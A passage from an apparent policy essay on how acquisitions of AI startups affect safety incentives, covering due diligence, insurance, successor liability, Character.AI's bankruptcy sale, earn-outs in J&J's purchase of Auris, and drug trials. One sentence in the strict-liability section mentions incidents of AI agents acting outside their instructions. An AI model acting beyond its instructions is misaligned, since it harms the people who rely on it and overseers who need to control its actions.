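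Training-data records show what a model learned from and can help a buyer trace a fault to its source. They can't establish that the model is sound, because data that passes safety screening can still produce a misaligned model, one that behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Many AI startups also build on a model that another company trained, and may have no records of that training.

Buyers do take some of these records seriously. *AI's Risks to M&A Deals Require Early Planning and Model Testing* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by three lawyers at Quarles & Brady, describes buyers who negotiate a right to walk away if a technical audit cannot verify where a model came from. These buyers want a log of every dataset and every round of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. They also ask for assurances about model cards, which describe a model's purpose and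 performance. Sellers without such evidence risk delays and a lower price.

The lawyers' reasoning assumes that retraining a model after closing may be too expensive to be realistic. They are mainly concerned with legal risk, and point to Anthropic's settlement of about $1.5 billion with authors, which also required the company to destroy the disputed datasets. But a startup could license every item in its training data and still produce a model that gives dangerous medical advice. Detailed data records also help safety investigators, so fear of copyright claims may lead founders to keep better evidence than safety concerns alone would.

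Contracts are changing in the same direction. The law firm Wachtell has noted a trend toward assurances written specifically about AI, according to *Acquisition Agreements* (2025), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog. Wertman (2025), of the contract-analysis company Noetica, found that sellers tend either to deny using AI at all or to describe a full system for governing it. An AI startup can hardly deny using AI, so it is left with the second, more demanding option. These accounts describe what lawyers and a software vendor see in contracts, but they don't measure how often buyers tested AI products for safety or how much the results changed the price.

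### Insurers that exclude AI

Insurers could supply some of the scrutiny that buyers lack the time or skill for. The law firm Foley Hoag's *M&AI* reports that deal insurers have started to examine how target companies use AI and are beginning to add exclusions. For example, according to Lockton, some insurers refuse to cover copyright infringement if the target has its own important AI model trained on publicly available data. A buyer that can't insure this risk has more reason to investigate it or to ask for a larger escrow.

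Exclusions are spreading faster in the policies that companies buy to cover their own liabilities. The insurer Berkley has introduced one for directors' and professional liability policies that applies to claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" (quoted in Policyholder Pulse). That could exclude almost everything an AI startup does from cover. Other insurers are narrowing their cover in different and sometimes inconsistent ways, according to the law firm Fenwick. Courts have not yet settled how broadly such wording applies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) includes a forecast that the first disputes will concern these two kinds of policy.

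An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to check whether a startup's AI is safe, so a broad exclusion removes a possible safety check as well as a source of compensation. Specialist insurers have more reason to check. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, lists Munich Re, Armilla and Testudo among those offering separate policies for AI failures. Ross (2026), writing for S&P Global, reports that Testudo also helps customers find and reduce their risks. A policy from such an insurer could give an acquirer useful evidence about a product's safety, because the insurer loses money if it misjudges the product. This evidence may not be widely available yet, since *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, from the privacy association IAPP, describes only initial signs that insurers consider a company's AI practices before offering cover.

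### Certification and outside audits

Before any buyer investigates, a careful startup can pay an outside body to examine its work, then show the result to every potential buyer. By Milgrom's reasoning, if most careful companies did this, buyers would treat the lack of such a result as a warning.

A certificate is evidence only about what the auditor examined. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. A company that meets it has procedures for assessing risk and assigning responsibility, which an acquirer may find valuable, but any particular model could still be unsafe. An audit of the model itself is more informative, though it can go out of date with the next release. The startup usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to keep the customer.

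Prices for this work vary with its scope, and many of the published figures come from companies that sell it. An audit also takes staff time. If two people in a ten-person startup spend three months preparing for one, that uses 5 percent of the company's working time for the year, possibly while a rival is launching. Much of the fee and staff time is fixed, whatever the company's size. A $200,000 audit would equal 2 percent of the sale price of a startup that sells for $10 million, but only 0.13 percent at $150 million.

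The founder's example gives a rough limit on what an audit can cost. The safety work costs $2 million and saves the founder $2.48 million if the founder can prove it was done, so an audit that supplies the proof is worth buying only if it costs less than $480,000. That might be enough for a thorough examination of a simple product. But if half of the likely buyers want only the staff and plan to close the product, the savings fall to $1.28 million. That is less than the safety work costs, so the founder would skip it even if the audit were free.

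## Who is liable after a sale

A buyer that misses a safety gap may be liable for the resulting harm, depending on the legal form of the purchase and the rules of successor liability. These rules determine when a buyer is responsible for harm caused by the company or product it bought. The legal form also matters to founders, because a buyer lowers its offer only for risks it expects to bear.

### Shares, mergers and assets

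When a buyer acquires a startup's shares, the company keeps all its existing liabilities, so someone its product injured before the sale can still sue it. The buyer can normally lose only what it has put into the company, so even a wealthy buyer could let the startup go bankrupt rather than pay a very large claim.

In a merger, two companies become one, and the survivor takes on the liabilities of both, including those nobody knew about. The California Court of Appeal's *Hernandez v. Enterprise Rent-A-Car Company of San Francisco* (2019) gives the example of a parent company that sold off its subsidiary's floor tile business and then merged with the remaining shell. The parent was liable for a man's asbestos-related cancer that came to light only after the merger. Buyers often avoid this liability by merging the startup with a subsidiary created for the purpose, which protects them in much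 the same way as buying shares.

In an asset purchase, the buyer takes the assets it wants, such as the code, model, brand and customer contracts, and leaves most debts with the old company. Townsend and Werling's *Identifying and Mitigating Liabilities in Medical Device M&A* tells buyers of device companies that structuring a deal this way can help isolate liability for past products.

Whatever form the sale takes, the buyer is responsible for its own conduct after closing. That responsibility covers more of the risk for AI than for most products. A ladder maker's old ladders stay in use for decades, but many AI agents run on servers controlled by the company that sells them. Once the buyer is running the agent, it is responsible for any new mistakes. Successor liability therefore mainly concerns accidents before closing, faults in work the agent had already delivered, and copies of the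 model that others had already downloaded.

### When a buyer of assets still pays for old harm

Most US states recognize four exceptions to the rule that an asset buyer does not take on the seller's debts. The simplest is express assumption, where the buyer agrees in the contract to take on a debt. Another is a de facto merger, an asset purchase that is in substance a merger, for example because the buyer pays entirely in its own shares and the seller promptly distributes them and dissolves. A third, mere continuation, applies when the buyer is really the old company under a new name. To decide whether it is, California courts look for shared officers, directors or shareholders, or for a price too low to meet creditors' claims.

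The de facto merger and mere continuation exceptions rarely apply to a cash purchase by an unrelated company. Indiana's highest court applies them only if the old owners have a stake in the new business, according to Justia's summary of *New Nello Operating Co., Inc. v. CompressAir*. Texas has abolished both by statute, as Business Law Today's *The Muddy Bog That Is Successor Liability* explains. A buyer that pays in shares is more exposed because the startup's founders and investors become part-owners of the buyer.

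The fourth exception is fraud, meaning a transfer designed to escape debts. A leading case, *Schmoll v. ACandS, Inc*, concerns Raymark Industries, which faced a huge number of asbestos claims. Its owners reorganized the business so that they held a new company, Raytech, which had the profitable operations. According to Quimbee's summary, Raytech then sold the old company and its asbestos liabilities to a litigation services firm for $1 million, nearly all of it in unsecured promissory notes. Judge Panner (1988) held Raytech liable anyway, and an appeals court agreed.

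The law firm Weil lists signs of fraud that courts look for, including a close relationship between the parties, a secret and hasty transfer, an inadequate price, and a seller that knew of a claim it could not pay. The sale of a startup to the highest of several bidders shows few of these signs.

Some states add a product-line rule, under which a buyer that keeps making the same products can be liable for units the old company sold. The leading case began when Herbert Ray fell from a ladder at a Los Angeles university in March 1969. The ladder's maker, Alad, had sold its factory, name and goodwill the previous July for about $207,000 and then dissolved. The buyer continued to make the same ladders under the same name with the same workers. None of the four exceptions applied, but in *Ray v. Alad Corp*, Justice Wright (1977) held that the buyer could be liable because the sale had left Ray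 with no practical remedy against the original maker, and because the buyer could estimate the risk, spread its cost across new customers, and was profiting from Alad's reputation. Wright added that if buyers escaped this liability, they would pay more for such businesses, which would give the old owners a windfall.

Only a minority of states have this rule, and in California it does not apply if the old company survives as a defendant that victims can sue. It also does not normally apply to a buyer that acquires the business out of a bankruptcy the buyer did not cause. The California Court of Appeal describes a man who was badly burned while installing an antenna and could not recover from the company that had bought the bankrupt maker's business, although it was selling the same model under the same name. In *Lefever v. K.P. Hovnanian Enterprises, Inc*, however, New Jersey's highest court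 held a buyer liable despite a bankruptcy sale. It is also unsettled how far product liability law covers software, so nobody can be sure how these rules would apply to an AI model.

### One injury under three forms of sale

Suppose that in March a startup's coding agent makes a mistake in a program that a hospital uses to calculate drug doses. In June a buyer pays $50 million for the startup, with 10 percent of the price in escrow. In December the mistake injures several patients, who can prove that the startup was at fault and caused $30 million in harm. Suppose also that the hospital owes nothing and no insurance covers the claim.

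| Form of sale | Who owes the patients | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | The startup, now the buyer's subsidiary | The buyer, as long as it keeps the subsidiary solvent; otherwise the patients bear what the subsidiary cannot pay |
| Merger into the buyer | The buyer | The buyer |
| Assets, after which the startup pays out the money and dissolves | The emptied startup, unless an exception makes the buyer liable | Mostly the patients |

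In the share purchase and the merger, the buyer might recover up to $5 million from the escrow if one of the sellers' assurances was false. The founders and investors would still keep the other $45 million. After a share purchase, a buyer that values the startup at $50 million would probably pay a $30 million claim to keep the company, but not a $300 million claim.

The form of the deal can also change the founder's decision about safety work. In the founder's example, a buyer that notices the gap spends $3 million to retrofit the product, because leaving the gap open would cost it $4 million on average. Suppose much of the risk comes from copies that customers have already installed, and an asset purchase leaves some of that liability behind, halving the buyer's expected cost to $2 million. The buyer then leaves the gap open and takes only $2 million off the price. The founder now saves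 $0.88 million by doing the safety work, down from $1.28 million. In this model, a deal that leaves liability behind weakens the founder's incentive to do the work and means the buyer won't do it later either.

### Recovering money from former shareholders

After the asset purchase, the patients could try to recover the money from whoever received it. Wright expected Ray to face "formidable and probably insuperable obstacles" in collecting from Alad's former stockholders or directors. Alad had paid its known debts before distributing the rest, and California law did not require it to reserve money for future injuries.

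Delaware law, which governs most venture-backed startups, requires more of a company that dissolves. The company must provide for claims that, based on the facts it knows, are likely to arise within ten years. A startup that did little testing knows few facts that would require it to set money aside. Former shareholders may have to return money, but each owes no more than a proportionate share of the claim and no more than they received. A fund that owned 40 percent of the startup would therefore owe the patients at most $12 million. By then the fund may have passed the money on to its own investors, and the patients might have to pursue dozens of other shareholders for the rest.

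These rules cover money that a dissolving company pays out. In a share purchase, the buyer pays the shareholders directly, so people with claims against the startup generally have no right to that money.

Courts can sometimes reverse payments that left a company unable to meet its debts, but they do not judge those payments by hindsight alone. Keene, a maker of asbestos insulation, faced its first asbestos lawsuit in the mid-1970s and later went through a complex restructuring. When it filed for bankruptcy in 1993, it faced nearly 100,000 lawsuits, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Second Circuit OKs Asset Sales Despite Significant Present and Future Liabilities*. Its creditors failed to undo the earlier transfers. The Middle Market's *A Roadmap for Escaping Divesting Backlash* reports that the court found Keene had, or believed it had, enough assets at the time to cover its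 probable liabilities. An appeals court agreed in 2004. Showing that investors in an AI startup should have foreseen claims would be harder still if the product had not yet hurt anyone.

### The bankruptcy sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Families had sued the company over teenagers' suicides and other harm. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that the company had settled five of the cases earlier that year and listed assets of $50 million to $100 million. Both founders had already returned to Google.

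Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) asks the court to let the company sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. The winning bidder for the app offered $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), and Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. If the judge approves the sales at a hearing due to start on December 7, people with unpaid claims will have to seek payment mainly from the money left in the bankrupt company, which they must share with its other creditors.

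The bidder for the app is an investment fund's acquisition company. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that it was formed the day before its first bid. The purchase would therefore give the chatbots to a new company with no record of running such a product safely. Forty-two state attorneys general have objected to the transfer of users' chats and want the buyer to keep Character.AI's original privacy promises. This was a rescue sale by a company losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so it is weak evidence of how a more successful startup would sell, but it shows that an acquirer need not be an established company with a lot to lose.

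### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Strict liability is gaining support in the United States after a series of incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI creates risks to digital infrastructure that no precaution can fully remove, and that existing law on ultrahazardous activities offers a way to decide who should pay. Desai, in *‘Strict liability’*, argues that the rule would shift risk from the public to the companies seeking the profits. A bipartisan group of senators wants civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

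Strict liability could make founders more willing to test. Under negligence, a test report that identifies a fault can help a victim prove that the company was careless. Under strict liability, the company owes compensation whether or not it knew about the fault, so it has less reason to avoid finding it. Victims also don't have to show which precaution the company should have taken, which can be very difficult when nobody fully understands why a model made a mistake.

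Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI developers into their customers' markets. It could discourage open-source releases because a developer that gives away its model's weights cannot control how people use them and may earn nothing to cover the damages. A developer liable for what its customers do with its model might also prefer to sell the final product itself, perhaps by buying a startup that already does. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, supports liability but rejects the argument that it makes regulation unnecessary.

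A stricter liability rule cannot make a startup pay more than it has. It also makes asset purchases more attractive, because the buyer can leave more liability behind. Lawmakers could counter this by extending successor liability at the same time.

Compulsory insurance could provide the missing money, but only if coverage continues after the sale. Wright noted that product liability policies usually cover accidents that happen while the policy is in effect, so a defunct company's policy is unlikely to provide compensation. Taft's *Successor Liability Risks in Asset Purchase Agreements* describes tail coverage, which pays for events that happen before a sale but come to light afterward. A law could require startups to buy similar coverage at the time of sale that also includes later injuries from products already in use.

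This would make founders pay for future risk before they leave. In the founder's example, the safety work costs $2 million and lowers the chance of an accident by 8 percentage points. If the insurer can see the work and charges only for expected losses, a founder who does it pays $2 million less for $25 million of cover (0.08 × $25 million), enough to pay for the work. But many insurers are now trying to exclude AI from their cover altogether.

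### Duties that depend on size

Some of the main AI safety laws apply only to very large models or companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, counting affiliated companies, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, has the same computing and revenue thresholds and takes effect in January 2027. The EU AI Act's strictest duties on general-purpose models have a lower computing threshold and no revenue test. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report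 serious incidents.

Most startups are far below these thresholds because they train small models or build on another company's models. A purchase does not change that, since it does not make their models larger. The main exception is a startup that has trained a very large model but has little revenue. SB 53 counts a new parent company's revenue toward the $500 million, so a purchase can bring such a startup under the stricter duties.

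The law is less clear if the buyer acquires only the model. SB 53 defines a developer as someone who trained a model or started to train it. A large AI developer would presumably have to cover a purchased model in its existing safety plan, but a bank that bought finished weights and did no further training might fall outside the law. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 addressed this by transferring the duties to whoever received full rights to the model.

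An acquisition can also raise the maximum fine. For most breaches of the EU act's rules on AI systems, the maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower for small companies and whichever is higher for large ones. A startup with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000. If it joins a group with a turnover of €10 billion, and regulators count the whole group, the maximum rises to €300 million.

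### Whether a richer owner makes founders more careful

A large buyer can have much more to lose than a startup, including its other products' reputation and its standing with regulators. This is a good reason to expect more care after the sale, provided the buyer has not structured the deal to shield itself from liability. But before the sale, the buyer's wealth affects the founder's decisions only through the sale price.

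Extending successor liability would lower acquisition prices, but might not reward careful founders. A sponsor's statement for a bill in the Alaska Legislature (2003) objected that buyers would discount the price for unknown liabilities, so sellers might receive less than fair value. Unless buyers could tell careful founders from careless ones, the discount would fall on both, as it does on sellers of good and bad used cars in Akerlof's model.

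If a buyer finds a specific risk, it can keep the sellers liable for it after the sale. Townsend and Werling describe an indemnity for a named problem, such as an unusual number of incident reports about one product, that the buyer can claim without proving that the sellers made a false statement. They recommend a long or unlimited term for regulatory action, because regulators can be slow to respond. Sellers' ordinary assurances last a median of 15 months in smaller deals, but most states let injured people sue for two to three years after an injury or its discovery. Founders can safely ignore much of the harm that surfaces after the assurances expire, unless the contract or the law makes them liable for it.

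Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI*, proposes personal legal consequences for AI executives who knowingly put the public at risk. Such a rule could hold founders liable even after their company is sold or dissolved. But a founder who never tested the product could plausibly deny knowing about the risk. A duty to run specified tests and keep the results would close that loophole, since skipping the tests would itself be a violation that a buyer could detect before paying. The duty would have to apply to small companies to affect most founders who expect to sell, and the cost would fall most heavily on the smallest companies.

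## Payments that depend on a launch or an approval

If a buyer still has doubts about a startup after inspecting it, the buyer can hold back part of the price until the outcome is known. A milestone payment is part of a price or investment that is due only if a stated event happens, usually by a deadline. The event might be a product launch, a regulator's approval or reaching a set level of sales. When the buyer owes the payment to a company's sellers, lawyers also call it an earn-out.

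In *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson*, Will (2024), a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, describes earn-outs as common, particularly when the seller is a private company. McGuireWoods' *Lessons for Life Sciences Dealmakers* calls them common in drug and device deals. They also appear in self-driving car deals. Part of SoftBank's investment in Cruise depended on later events, as did the shares that Uber promised to Otto's sellers.

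Earn-outs let two sides make a deal even when they disagree about a company's prospects. Suppose a product would be worth $100 million to a startup that kept it and $120 million to a buyer, but only if a regulator approves it. The founders put the chance of approval at 80 percent and the buyer puts it at 40 percent, so the founders want at least $80 million in cash and the buyer will pay no more than $48 million. If the buyer instead promises $110 million on approval, both sides can accept, because the founders value the promise at $88 million and the buyer expects it to cost $44 million.

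### What a month of testing costs the sellers

Suppose a buyer owes the sellers $20 million if the product launches within a year of closing, and the engineers want one more month to test it. If that month lowers the chance of meeting the deadline from 90 to 70 percent, it costs the sellers $4 million on average. Without a deadline, the month would cost them only about $160,000, the loss from receiving $20 million a month later at an interest rate of 10 percent a year. Nearly all the pressure to skip the extra testing therefore comes from the deadline. That pressure is weak while the team has months to spare and strongest near the end, when the finished product is ready for testing.

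The buyer has the opposite incentive, because a missed deadline saves it $20 million. It may gladly allow more testing, or find other reasons to delay. The effect of a launch payment on safety depends on whether the founders or the buyer decides when the product is ready.

Suppose the $20 million is due when a regulator approves the product, and the regulator wants the test results. If the extra month raises the chance of approval in time from 60 to 75 percent, it earns the sellers $3 million on average. A payment like this can also change what a founder does before the sale. In the founder's example, there is a 40 percent chance that a buyer purchases the company without noticing the missing safety work. If the missing work then lowers the chance of approval by the same 15 percentage points, doing it saves the founder another $1.2 million on average (0.4 × $3 million). The regulator's review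 thus makes up for the buyer's weak inspection by raising the total savings from $1.28 million to $2.48 million, more than the $2 million the work costs.

A payment that depends on approval gives the sellers a reason to produce only the evidence that the regulator asks for, because any further test takes time and might reveal a fault that delays approval. Most AI products do not need a regulator's approval before launch, although many of those that count as medical devices do.

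### Johnson & Johnson's purchase of Auris Health

An unusually well-documented dispute over milestone payments concerns Auris Health, a venture-backed maker of surgical robots. Its founder, Frederic Moll, had earlier founded Intuitive Surgical, the market leader. Auris's Monarch robot steered a flexible tube through the airways to find and sample lung growths. Its larger iPlatform robot, still a prototype, had six arms for abdominal surgery. Johnson & Johnson (J&J) was years behind schedule with its own surgical robot, Verb. In February 2019, J&J agreed to pay $3.4 billion in cash for Auris, plus up to $2.35 billion for reaching ten milestones.

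| Event | Deadline | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| iPlatform cleared for one upper and one lower abdominal procedure | End of 2021 | $400 million |
| iPlatform cleared for four groups of more complex procedures | End of 2023 | $150 million each |
| Either robot cleared for removing early cancers from the digestive tract | End of 2023 | $150 million |
| Monarch cleared for urinary tract procedures | End of 2020 | $100 million |
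| Monarch cleared for destroying soft tissue | End of 2022 | $100 million |
| Total robot sales of $575 million | End of 2022 | $500 million |
| Total robot sales of $1.65 billion | End of 2024 | $500 million |

The contract required each clearance to come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through its 510(k) process, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

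The earn-out moved much of the risk of failure from J&J to Auris's shareholders. Disagreement about the odds does not explain these terms, since J&J put the chance of the first iPlatform clearance at 85 percent, higher than the 65 percent estimated by Auris's own financial adviser. The earn-out may also have made a thorough inspection seem less urgent. In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026), the Delaware Supreme Court notes that the companies postponed a deeper technical review until after closing, when 41 percent of the maximum price still depended on later results.

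Auris accepted the earn-out in return for two promises. J&J would pursue the clearances with the effort it usually gave a "priority" device, and it would not let the cost of the payments influence its decisions. When deciding how much effort to make, J&J could consider safety, recalls and advice from regulators.

Will found that J&J broke these promises within weeks of closing, when it made iPlatform compete against Verb in a series of surgical tests called Project Manhattan. More than 80 Auris employees supported 25 days of lab work. Engineers largely suspended normal development and patched the prototype with what their leader called "Band-Aids, duct tape, and baling wire." iPlatform did well enough for J&J to prefer it, but J&J then combined it with parts of Verb and moved more than 200 Verb employees onto the project. Within a year, every engineer on iPlatform's original clinical engineering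 team had left, taking their knowledge of the robot's weaknesses with them.

J&J knew that combining the robots would cause delay. When its chief executive, Alex Gorsky, asked why the combined robot had a lower valuation than the two separate ones, a senior executive replied that the valuation improved once you considered what would happen to the earn-out. In April 2020, J&J cut the value of the iPlatform and sales milestones in its accounts to zero, producing a paper profit of $983.6 million. It blamed the FDA, which had closed the 510(k) route to new surgical robots and would instead require De Novo review, meant for devices with no close equivalent. Will found that this change would have added only about two months. J&J shelved iPlatform by the end of 2021. Arnold & Porter's *Efforts and Earnouts* (2026) reports that Auris reached none of the ten milestones.

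### A patient's death that the buyer did not disclose

The Monarch milestone for destroying soft tissue depended on a J&J catheter that heats tissue with microwaves. In December 2018, while the companies were discussing a deal, a patient in a ten-person study of the catheter died some weeks after treatment. The FDA began an inspection that month to find out whether J&J's subsidiary should have obtained permission before starting the study. J&J's deal team knew of the death and the investigation by January 14. On January 24, Gorsky told Moll that the $100 million milestone was so certain that J&J considered it effectively part of the upfront price. Auris learned of the death only after the sale closed.

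Will held that this was fraud. The buyer had hidden a safety problem from the seller, whereas the usual worry is that the seller will hide one. Founders who agree to wait for part of their money therefore have a reason to inspect the buyer's products and safety record, just as the buyer inspects theirs.

The FDA later concluded that using the catheter on lung growths posed a significant risk and that the study had needed permission. J&J spent some time trying to change the agency's mind. In court, the sellers argued that J&J should have promptly started a new clinical study, because Monarch needed one to get the clearance that would trigger their payment. This fits the argument that approval payments create demand for safety evidence, although the sellers said this years later, while seeking damages.

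Will rejected that part of their claim. The contract let J&J consider the catheter's regulatory status and the FDA's advice, so its slower response was not a breach. A buyer's promise to pursue a milestone can therefore allow delay after a safety problem. But the sellers still lose the milestone payment if the delay runs past the deadline, and here they recovered money for the milestone only because J&J had misled them about it.

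### The damages and the appeal

The 2024 award exceeded $1 billion with interest. Nobody could know which clearances iPlatform would have earned, so Will multiplied each payment by the average of the probabilities the two sides had estimated in 2019. For the first milestone, the estimates were 65 and 85 percent, so the calculation was 75 percent of $400 million, or $300 million. The fraud damages were about $61 million before interest, based on an 85 percent chance of receiving $100 million a few years later.

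In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the award for the first milestone. Weinstein, Richter and colleagues also attribute $300 million to that milestone in *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*. LeGrow reasoned that J&J had no duty to seek the first clearance by another route, because the contract specified the 510(k) route and the companies could have foreseen the FDA closing it. The court upheld the other liability findings, including fraud. Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the sellers, puts the final judgment at about $811 million.

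*Earnout Lessons from Del. Supreme Court Decision in J&J v. Fortis Advisors* (2026), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog, passes on advice that contracts should allow for a regulator replacing or abolishing the approval a payment depends on. The advice concerns drugs and devices, but it matters at least as much for AI, where many of the rules are only a few years old. If a contract names one type of approval and a new law replaces that approval, the sellers may lose their payment even if the product is safe.

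The wording of the buyer's promise also matters. In a dispute over Medtronic's purchase of Companion, another device maker, the sellers failed to show that Medtronic had acted primarily to prevent the milestones from being met, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Earnouts*. Auris's sellers had a stronger contract, which required them to show only that J&J had given iPlatform less effort than a priority device would get.

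### How the milestones affected safety evidence

Sellers can negotiate to reduce the evidence a payment depends on, as Auris did with J&J. J&J's draft tied the first iPlatform payment to clearance for "general surgery," which would have required Auris to show that the robot was safe and effective in the most complex procedure of that group. Auris had this changed to any one upper and one lower abdominal procedure. It also changed "lung tissue" to "soft tissue" in the Monarch milestone, believing that the new wording would not require clinical testing. After the sale, Moll urged J&J to seek clearance with the "smallest and most efficient clinical effort" and to do only the clinical work that the FDA had defined. J&J's head of device research worried that the milestone incentives "may not drive the right behaviors."

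In this case, the sellers' wish to be paid on time favored a more cautious first product, so the milestones did not necessarily make iPlatform more dangerous. Makers of complex devices commonly start with a simple version and easier operations, and Will found that safety was a reason to do so. J&J was pressing for gastric bypass, a harder operation that would have helped it sell more surgical instruments.

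J&J shelved iPlatform before the FDA had cleared it, so the robot has no record of recalls or injuries to compare with other robots' records. A statistical test would need such records for many similar products, some acquired with milestone payments and some without. The evidence given here for a link between milestones and safety is one model and one case. Researchers also can't use lawsuits to work out how often buyers pay earn-outs, because sellers who are paid have no reason to sue.

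### Paying for safety results

A contract could instead tie payment to how safe the product turns out to be. The simplest version would pay the sellers if no serious accident happened within, say, two years. But most sellers who neglected safety would still be paid. If skipping the safety work raised the chance of an accident from 2 to 10 percent, nine in ten sellers who skipped it would still receive the payment.

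Such a payment would therefore have to be very large to change the founder's decision. Each $1 million that depends on a clean record adds only $32,000 to the savings from doing the work (0.4 × 0.08 × $1 million). The founder needs another $720,000 to break even, so $22.5 million of the price would have to depend on a clean record. The amount would be larger if an accident could happen after the two years are up.

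Smaller, more frequent failures, such as a coding agent deleting the wrong file, are easier to measure. The two sides would need to track a rate per task, since a count of failures would penalize the sellers if the buyer found more customers. If the target were fewer than one serious failure per million tasks, confirming it would take about 3 million tasks without a failure, by the same arithmetic as in a buyer's inspection. An agent that handles 100,000 tasks a day could do this in a month, but one that handles 1,000 a day would need more than eight years.

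Both sides could manipulate the result. Founders who still run the product could define incidents narrowly, discourage customers from reporting them, or train the model on tasks that resemble the agreed test. An engineer who logged a borderline case might cost colleagues millions. The buyer could sell the agent to customers with riskier uses, cut the staff who monitor it, or count trivial errors as failures. A buyer that would save $20 million if one more minor incident occurred has little reason to prevent it. A payment that shrinks a little with each failure would weaken these temptations, because no single incident would decide the whole amount.

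An outside tester could make cheating harder by using tasks that neither side has seen. The contract would also have to specify which version of the product to test. A buyer may retrain a startup's model or combine it with its own, as J&J combined iPlatform with Verb, and the results would then be a poor measure of the founder's work. Testing the version the buyer received would avoid this, but it would miss faults that appear only after long use.

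The buyer could also pay for safety evidence regardless of what it shows. For example, the buyer could pay part of the price when the sellers complete an agreed set of tests and hand over full incident logs. Sellers would then have no reason to hide a bad result to collect that payment. They would earn nothing extra for a good result, so this would work best alongside a payment that depends on the outside tester's findings.

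If the parties still want a launch payment, they can extend its deadline by however long the agreed safety tests take. In the launch example, this would cut the sellers' cost of another month of testing from about $4 million to $160,000. Sellers might try to pass off ordinary delays as safety testing, so the contract would need to list the tests in advance or name someone independent to approve each extension.

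## Drug development: what buyers continue, stop and pay to test

The approval payments that Johnson & Johnson promised for Auris depended on a regulator that asks for the same evidence whoever owns the product. Drug companies have worked under such a regulator for decades. Commercial databases track thousands of their projects from one owner to the next, so economists can study what buyers do with a drug startup's unfinished work. There are no comparable data on AI startups.

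### Who pays for which trials

A drug normally has to pass three phases of trials in people before the FDA approves it. Phase I usually involves fewer than 30 people and tests whether the drug is safe. Phase II tests safety and effectiveness in up to a few hundred patients, and Phase III may involve several thousand. After approval, the company that sells the drug must keep reporting side effects.

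Small companies find many of the drugs, and large ones often pay for the later stages. Al-Chanati, Cattivelli and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions*, cite an estimate that by the late 2010s startups were originating about 70 percent of the drugs in development in the United States. They also cite a study of first-of-their-kind cancer drugs, which found that small biotech companies originated 46 percent and large companies working alone only 14 percent, but that large companies helped launch 76 percent. Cost is a major reason large companies get involved. In 2013 dollars, an average Phase I trial cost $25.3 million and an average Phase III trial $255.4 million.

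Drug startups depend less on a sale than AI startups do. Of the venture-backed biotech companies that closed, were sold or went public between 2005 and 2015, about 55 percent closed, 24 percent were sold and 21 percent went public. Sales were thus only slightly more common than public listings, whereas they make up about 95 percent of exits among US startups in general.

### Why trial results are worth money

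A startup that tests its product voluntarily may struggle to get paid for the tests, because a buyer may not notice or care about them. But a buyer that wants to sell a drug needs the results of the required trials, so it must either pay the startup for them or run the trials itself. The buyer also knows what to look for, because the FDA expects certain evidence at each phase. A public registry lists many of the trials that a startup began, including ones it abandoned. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) treats each step in a drug's development as credible evidence of serious work, because the steps are standardized and expensive.

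Al-Chanati and colleagues quote estimates that about 11.8 percent of drugs that enter Phase I eventually win approval, compared with 19.9 percent of those that enter Phase II. If approval makes a drug worth $1 billion, moving from Phase I to Phase II raises its expected value from $118 million to $199 million, ignoring the remaining costs and delay. Much of that increase comes from knowing that the drug did not prove too dangerous in its first trial.

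In the founder's example, safety work pays for itself if the buyer always notices when it is missing. But a founder will still leave a trial to a buyer that can run it for less. If the buyer could do the founder's $2 million of work for $1 million, it would take only $1 million off the price. This form of the transfer claim is fairly harmless, because nobody can sell the drug to the public until someone has done the trial.

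Required trials don't remove the pressure to hurry. Al-Chanati and colleagues quote a *New England Journal of Medicine* article saying that small drug companies' limited funding creates demand for short timelines, because the companies need to show investors progress.

### Killer acquisitions

Cunningham and colleagues studied what happens to a drug project when the buyer already has a competing drug. In one of their examples, Questcor had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug used to treat infantile spasms. In 2013 it bought the US rights to Synacthen, a possible competitor, and did not develop it. In their model, a company can gain from buying a drug and not developing it, even if the new drug is better than its own, because the new drug would take sales from its existing profitable product.

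The study covers 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies began between 1989 and 2010. About 22 percent belonged to companies that were later acquired. It counts a project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same condition in the same way, for example by blocking calcium channels to lower blood pressure. Just under a quarter of the acquired projects overlapped. For each project and year, the researchers recorded whether there was any sign of development, such as a new trial or patent application, and found one in 19.9 percent of cases.

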